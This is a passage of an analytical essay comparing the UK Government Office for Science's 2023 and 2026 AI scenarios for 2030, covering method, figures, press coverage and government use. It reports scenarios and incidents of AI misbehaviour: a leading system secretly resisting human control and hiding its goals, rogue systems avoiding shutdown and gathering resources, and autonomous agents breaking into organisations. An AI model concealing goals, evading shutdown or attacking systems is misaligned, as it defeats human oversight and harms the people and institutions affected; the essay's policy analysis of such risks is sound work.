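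The entries have some basis in the report, because GO-Science listed implications for policy after each scenario, and some of them come close to advice. It wrote, for example, that policymakers would "need to ensure" that developers design ways to recall and contain a model before anything goes wrong. It also named bias, skills and international cooperation as areas where action would help in any scenario. But most of the implications are things to "consider", several involve trade-offs, and they depend on a scenario that may not happen. A database entry has no room for those qualifications. The entry on data protection goes further than the report by mentioning transfers of data across borders, which Annex C doesn't discuss. This is probably because the database sorts documents into fixed categories of regulation, and a book of scenarios doesn't fit any of them.

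Two people at the law firm Burges Salmon were more careful in a summary that their colleague Whittaker posted, *Policymaking for Frontier AI in 2030*. They wrote that the scenarios were not predictions, repeated all the limits that GO-Science had stated, and didn't call anything a recommendation. They credited the report to DSIT, an easy mistake because the report is on a DSIT web page.

GO-Science attributed the workshop findings to "members of the public we spoke to". The summary that Whittaker posted attributes them to "the public", which it describes as concerned about safety and holding government and regulators responsible for it. Someone who read only the summary could not tell that these were the opinions of 32 people.

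The reception inside government seems to have been warmer. In 2026, GO-Science wrote that the scenarios were "in regular demand" and that departments had used them widely. McLean added in the foreword that departments had tested policies against them. GO-Science was describing its own work and gave no examples there, so it is hard to tell whether any policy changed as a result.

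## The scenarios rewritten in 2026

On 15 June 2026, GO-Science published a replacement for the 2023 scenarios, less than fourteen months after the full version of the old set came out. It said that AI systems had become far more capable, investment and use had grown fast, and international politics had changed. The new scenarios are Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Like the old ones, they end in 2030, but they cover four and a half years instead of about seven.

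### How GO-Science built the new set

In 2023 the scenario team considered two extreme outcomes for each of the five critical uncertainties, cut the resulting 32 combinations to 13 and let experts vote for the final five. GO-Science wrote that it used the same method again, but it describes revising the earlier work. Staff reviewed the old critical uncertainties, decided that they still covered the main questions, and made some changes after peer reviewers commented. They then rewrote the evidence and the stories from scratch and tested the stories in workshops. GO-Science doesn't mention a new vote or a new search through the possible combinations.

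The team added a sixth uncertainty, labour displacement, which raised the number of possible combinations to 64. Labour displacement had been part of the uncertainty about how widely people use AI, which reviewers thought confused use with its effect on jobs. The team also moved limits on compute and data into the capability uncertainty and renamed "safety" as "security", as the government had done with its AI Safety Institute in 2025.

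Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops. GO-Science names 16 outside experts who reviewed or advised on the work, and only two of them, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM, worked for companies that develop AI. Industry was better represented on the 2023 list.

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. A high score means more of what the heading names, so it is good for security but bad for jobs.

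| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are less precise than they look. GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the story but a 2 in the annex on changes, and some written descriptions of its charts differ by a point from the scores in the text. The scale is also relative to the present. A 1 for capability in 2026 still means systems that are "substantially more capable than those available today", and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use.

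### Three speeds of progress

The scenarios fall into three groups, depending on whether AI progress has slowed, continued at the same pace or taken off by 2030. GO-Science describes the compute behind each one in words.

| Pace | Scenario | What the best systems can do by 2030 | What happens to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Slow Burn | Beat experts at programming and other work that a computer can check, but struggle with open-ended tasks | Shortages slow progress after 2028, along with poor data and the limits of current designs |
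| Slowed | Open Frontier | The same | Conflict disrupts chip supply after 2028, and businesses turn to open models that need less compute |
| Continued | Augmented Growth | Match the average person at most cognitive tasks and do most remote work | Bigger training runs keep paying off, but demand outruns power grids and data centres |
| Continued | Transformation Economy | The same, from 2029 | Only two US companies can afford the largest training runs, and the UK relies on European cloud computing |
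| Taken off | Take-Off | Beat experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | Shortages restrict use only slightly, while AI speeds up AI research |

No scenario gives a figure for training compute, chips or spending, so nobody will be able to check their assumptions as precisely as the discussion paper's $150 billion training run. GO-Science did list the conditions for the scenarios where AI spreads furthest and replaces the most workers. Investment in computing would have to accelerate, and both the total power of AI chips and the efficiency of training would have to keep growing exponentially. Using AI for a job would have to become much cheaper than paying a person. The UK would need continued access to foreign models, and neither regulation nor a public backlash could get in the way. GO-Science called this combination highly uncertain and recommended more modelling, which is a better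 way to handle a trend than giving only a growth rate, as in 2023.

The 2026 version gave no probabilities and few other numbers. In Transformation Economy, only half the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs, and open models trail the best closed ones by about 18 months. In Take-Off, the public gets systems that are about six months old. In Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by as much as a third during the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year, which fits the scenario's claim that growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s.

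### Figures that don't fit together

GO-Science relied partly on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with 50% reliability. In the introduction it reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling about every three months. In the evidence annex it says that the length doubles approximately every seven months, a rate at which 4 minutes would have become only about 40 minutes over the same period. Both rates may be defensible, since the seven-month figure describes a longer period and the three-month figure depends heavily on which two models are compared, but they imply very different time horizons for 2030.

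Even the slower rate is awkward for the slow scenarios. In them, progress slows "after 2028". Thirty-four months pass between February 2026 and the end of 2028, so the time horizon by then would be

12 hours × 2<sup>34/7</sup> ≈ 350 hours,

or about two months of full-time work. Yet the annex on capability trajectories has the slowed systems of 2030 completing tasks that would take an experienced person "days". They would pass a working week in early 2027, well before the slowdown begins.

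In the scenarios with continued progress, systems can do tasks of "a month or longer". If task length keeps doubling every seven months, systems would reach that level in spring 2028 and could do tasks of nearly two years by the end of 2030.

GO-Science warned that its trajectories were "not a simple extrapolation" from any benchmark, and that METR's data covers tidy software tasks rather than messier work. Success half the time is also a low standard, and an agent's horizon is shorter if it must succeed nearly every time. These are good reasons not to expect an exact match, but they don't explain why a slowdown that starts after 2028 leaves AI short of where the trend would have put it in 2027.

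The compute figures have similar problems. GO-Science wrote that training compute had grown by more than 400% a year since 2010, citing a work whose title gives a doubling time of roughly six months. Two doublings a year are a fourfold rise, or 300% growth. GO-Science also reported that the performance of leading computing clusters doubles every ten months and that "in line with this trend" clusters could be up to 20 times more powerful by 2028. At that rate, starting from June 2026, clusters would be about eight times more powerful by the end of 2028 and would reach 20 times only in early 2030. None of these errors changes a scenario, because the scenarios don't use the numbers, but officials had made the same kind of mistake with rates and totals in the 2023 papers.

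### Better futures and government action

A fair criticism of the 2023 scenarios is that none of them described a good future. GO-Science added Augmented Growth "to help provide a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". In this scenario, people keep control of most tasks, wages rise, AI improves public services and unemployment stays stable, but many workers lose skills and struggle when the systems fail, and countries suspect each other of breaking the rules. Unlike the four-page "vision" in Annex C, it gives policymakers something concrete to aim for, with causes and side effects.

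The hopeful futures go no higher than the middle level of capability. The only future with very capable AI is Take-Off, where the leading system secretly resists human control. It scores 1 for security, whereas the old Knife Edge scenario scored 4. GO-Science said the change reflected the scenario's themes more accurately, but it leaves no future that combines extremely capable AI with reasonably good control over it. A department that wanted to plan for that case would have to write its own scenario.

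As in 2023, GO-Science also left out any new action by the UK government. This is harder to do in a hopeful scenario. In Augmented Growth, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed shared safety standards, and the UK is a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Patients also get better care through AI, which in Britain would depend largely on decisions about the National Health Service. So the most favourable future assumes that some British policy has already succeeded. Someone using it to test whether the UK should join an international agreement would find the agreement already in place.

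The two worst futures for jobs are Transformation Economy and Take-Off. In Transformation Economy, high energy prices and planning rules hold back British data centres, profits go abroad and growth falls. In Take-Off, AI replaces even more workers, but growth is rapid and the economic assumptions include a boom in UK AI infrastructure. GO-Science attributes the difference in growth to investment and to spending by the rich. It doesn't explain why energy prices and planning rules don't hold back infrastructure in Take-Off, even though the government has taken no new action in either future.

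### From the old five to the new five

An annex to the new report matches each new scenario with its nearest predecessor.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI slows from a much higher level, and companies still find ways to turn existing models into products |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | More attention to the benefits of cheap open models; capability score cut from 3 to 1 |
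| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | General systems do the replacing, where narrow ones did before; adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | AI hides its goals from people; safety cut from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | None, though some themes went into Take-Off | Powerful open-source agents lose their own scenario |
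| None | Augmented Growth | New |

GO-Science does not list mistakes in the old scenarios, but its explanations for the changes imply several. AI was "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", so the old pessimistic scenario was too pessimistic. The old workforce scenario wrongly combined large-scale job losses with only moderate business use of AI. Two of the five scenarios overlapped too much, and the danger of AI pursuing its own goals needed a clearer description. GO-Science did not compare the old scenarios with what had happened since, which would have shown departments how far to trust the method.

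The scores in the annex can mislead because the scale has moved. The Wild West's capability score fell from 3 to 1, even though its 2026 version, Open Frontier, describes more capable AI. The old scenario was about "moderately capable" systems, while Open Frontier's systems write nearly all code and outperform experts in cybersecurity. The score fell because ordinary AI in 2026 was already more capable than what counted as mid-level in 2023.

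Very capable AI also comes sooner. In Knife Edge, by 2030 a company only claims to have matched people, whereas in Take-Off, AI is better than experts from 2029 and already controls critical systems in 2030.

The scenarios now diverge later. The 2023 set placed the decisive events in 2025, while in the new set the slowdowns come after 2028 and the big shifts in employment from 2029. Until then, AI could improve at much the same pace in all five scenarios. GO-Science says the scenarios can provide early warning and tells readers to ask what they would need to monitor, but it doesn't list any indicators. A department that tracked only AI capabilities might not know which scenario it was in until most of the period had passed. Chip supply, the price gap between open and closed models, and hiring of junior staff would probably differ between scenarios sooner.

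### The 2023 futures and the events of 2026

GO-Science expected the real future to mix elements of all five 2023 scenarios, so the comparison has to go feature by feature.

| Feature | Position in 2026 | Nearest 2023 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents complete some software tasks that take skilled people 12 hours | Unpredictable Advanced AI or Knife Edge |
| Who controls it | A few US companies lead, with open models about three months behind | Between Knife Edge and Wild West |
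| Safety | States use AI to run cyber-attacks, and agents have broken into organisations | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| Everyday use | Some 800 million people a week used ChatGPT by late 2025 | Knife Edge |
| Business use | About one UK firm in four uses AI, and in those firms under a third of staff do | AI Disappoints |
| Jobs | Hiring has slowed more in junior and exposed roles, but the cause is unproven | An early stage of AI Disrupts the Workforce |
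| International politics | Rivalry between the US and China, and fragmented cooperation | Wild West or Knife Edge |

Most of these facts come from GO-Science's evidence annex, which cites, for instance, the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. The evidence on break-ins by AI agents is newer. *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, the Saudi newspaper Okaz's summary of reporting by The Times in October 2026, lists incidents in which autonomous AI models broke into the systems of companies and institutions. In the best-known case, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July, as METR reported in August.

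No single 2023 scenario fits, but the nearest on safety is Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which capable agents cause serious harm through both misuse and accidents. That scenario wrongly had open-source developers releasing the agents, whereas the Hugging Face agents belonged to a leading company that was running a test. A few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the new set merged this scenario into one with superhuman AI in 2029. The merger was reasonable in principle, but it tied accidents with autonomous agents to superhuman AI, and agents well short of that level were already causing them.

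AI Disappoints has fared worst on capability and rather well on business use. In the 2023 scenario, adoption was slow largely because AI was unreliable. In fact, AI improved quickly and most firms still didn't use it. GO-Science acknowledges in the new report that high capability could coexist with low adoption because of law, culture or the way organisations work, but it lists this as a limitation and gives it no scenario. That combination probably deserved a scenario, since it describes the position in 2026 quite well.

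Public concern about AI has grown as well. The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which one in three people in the UK put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 15% a year earlier. More people chose nuclear war (58%) and climate change (43%). The question asked people to rank causes, so it doesn't show that a third of them expect extinction. The old workforce scenario included a public backlash, but it was over jobs.

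### Whether events have already overtaken the new set

Slow Burn fits the facts least well. In its 2030, AI systems "can still act unexpectedly but there has been limited fallout", and the examples are agents that delete emails or fall for an attacker's tricks. By late 2026, agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Things could still settle down by 2030, since developers may fix the causes, but the scenario describes the mildest plausible future and is already milder than the present. Its task length is also already below the present level.

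In the Open Frontier scenario, rogue systems sometimes coordinate huge numbers of copies, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Part of this came true almost at once, when the Hugging Face attack showed coordination between hundreds of agents, though not the other behaviours. GO-Science had linked such events to open models, which are harder to monitor. A department that took the scenario literally would have been watching the wrong developers, though open models may still be the greater danger in the long run.

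Slow Burn's account of jobs and business use has held up much better, as has Transformation Economy's account of dependence on American companies. CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn* reports an October 2026 letter from the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The council warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little influence over the technology. It wanted a single official in charge of the UK's independence in AI, and suggested exploring a publicly governed British model. Its warning describes an early form of the future in Transformation Economy, where the UK imports AI services and profits flow overseas.

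None of the five scenarios is impossible, which is unsurprising after four months, but the low end of the set looks out of date.

### A plateau and a deliberate slowdown

The international AI safety report led by Yoshua Bengio allows for slower progress. More than 100 experts produced the edition of 3 February 2026, which Computer Weekly covered in *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). They wrote that by 2030 progress "could plateau near current capability levels, slow, remain steady, or accelerate dramatically". Energy, data and chip production could all hold it back.

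| Path to 2030 | International report | GO-Science's 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau near current levels | Yes | None |
| Slower progress | Yes | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Steady progress | Yes | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Dramatic acceleration | Yes | Take-Off |

GO-Science cites the international report but leaves out the plateau, and one of its key findings is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". There is a case for this, since progress between February and June was fast and companies would keep finding uses for existing models even if no better one appeared. But scenarios are meant to test plans, and a plateau is a demanding test. A government that pays for data centres, or cuts staff because it expects better software, would learn more from a future in which software stays roughly as it is than from one in which AI writes nearly all code.

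The two documents also differ in scope. The international report gives its range in one sentence about capability, while each GO-Science scenario describes an economy, a labour market and a foreign policy. A wide range is much easier to cover in a sentence. OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* also presents four scenarios for AI progress, including a possible slowdown, as a baseline for studying its effects. GO-Science's references list it under H. Hobbs, and a Hamish Hobbs was among GO-Science's reviewers, so the OECD and GO-Science exercises are probably not fully independent.

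Neither GO-Science's slow scenarios nor Computer Weekly's list of causes includes a deliberate slowdown. In Slow Burn the obstacles are technical, and in Open Frontier they come from a war over chip supply. The National reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that greater caution was needed. They may not act on this, and a company has commercial reasons to want its rivals to slow down. Still, the scenario rules exclude only new UK policy, so GO-Science could have included a slowdown chosen by companies or other governments. Unlike in Slow Burn, the technology would remain within reach, and the pressure to break any agreement to slow down would grow every year.

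### What departments have done with it

Angela McLean wrote in her foreword that she wanted the scenarios to become a shared baseline for long-term planning across government. The new report has one worked example, from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). DHSC must have worked from a draft, because its example appears in the published version.

According to GO-Science, DHSC kept the framework but treated highly capable AI as a given. Officials thought the question for health was how the UK would deploy, govern and profit from advanced AI, whether or not it had built any. They reinterpreted four of the other uncertainties for their field. Global cooperation, for example, became partly a question of whether the UK builds its AI or buys it. They chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each beyond 2030, and examined the effects on the health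 system, social care, patients, staff and fairness. Then they interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, coded the transcripts by theme, and used the results to refine the scenarios.

This is a careful piece of work, and the interviews improve on reading five stories in a meeting room. The weak point is the choice of scenarios. DHSC dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the only futures in which AI slows down. In effect, it planned as if they had zero probability, although the framework it borrowed deliberately has no probabilities. Disappointing AI would hurt hospitals most if managers had already planned for fewer staff. Open Frontier also has the most attacks on infrastructure by criminals with cheap tools, and hospitals are an obvious target. A ministry with limited time can't test everything, but including one slow scenario would have taken little extra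 work.

GO-Science doesn't report what DHSC found or whether it changed a policy, so the example shows how to use the scenarios but not whether they help.

Other government discussions cover the same subjects without any visible link to the scenarios. Okaz, relaying a report in The Times, describes a Cabinet briefing by the heads of the UK's three main intelligence agencies, in which Ken McCallum of MI5 told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about. One minister compared the moment to the early stages of the Covid pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis, when people saw warning signs and did too little. The briefing was part of a roughly annual review, not a response to an imminent threat. Okaz's account doesn't mention the five futures. A historical analogy is also a kind of scenario, but its outcome is already known, and GO-Science's method is partly meant to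 stop people reasoning from the last crisis.

The same report says the government hopes to agree a global code for AI at next year's G20 summit in Manchester. Such a code would move the world towards the cooperation in Augmented Growth, and would be a natural policy to test against the other four scenarios.

The Tony Blair Institute has proposed that governments use AI to simulate the probable consequences of a policy before committing to it, The National reports. These simulations would supply the likelihoods that GO-Science declined to estimate. But a simulation of Britain in 2030 would have to assume how capable AI will be by then, and experts disagree about that.

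### What the press kept

The new scenarios got more attention than the old ones had at Bletchley, and the coverage also conveyed the main caveat better. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), written for civil servants, summarises all five futures and quotes McLean saying that "they are not predictions". Financial Express's *AI and 2030*, written for a general audience in India, says that the scenarios report "does not predict what will happen".

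Both then treat parts of it as a forecast. Financial Express uses the scenarios to support a list of five changes that could shape AI by the end of the decade. It puts them beside a researcher's warning that AI could "kill us all" and the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there is effectively no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Global Government Forum writes that "the government expects" the market for frontier AI to remain highly concentrated, although a line on every page of the PDF says it is not a statement of government policy. Global Government Forum also leaves out two caveats that matter to its readers: GO-Science did not estimate how likely the scenarios are, and the stories assume no new UK policy.

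It also wrongly describes the scales as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome. They run from low to high, for example from weaker to stronger AI, and the writers considered both ends plausible.

GO-Science is partly responsible for the forecasts. Its key findings use "will" and "expected to", as in the finding about a concentrated market. That finding implies that Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, is less likely than the other four futures. The warning that the findings "should not be interpreted as predictions" is in the fourth chapter. The executive summary, which most journalists and ministers will read first, gives the same findings without it.
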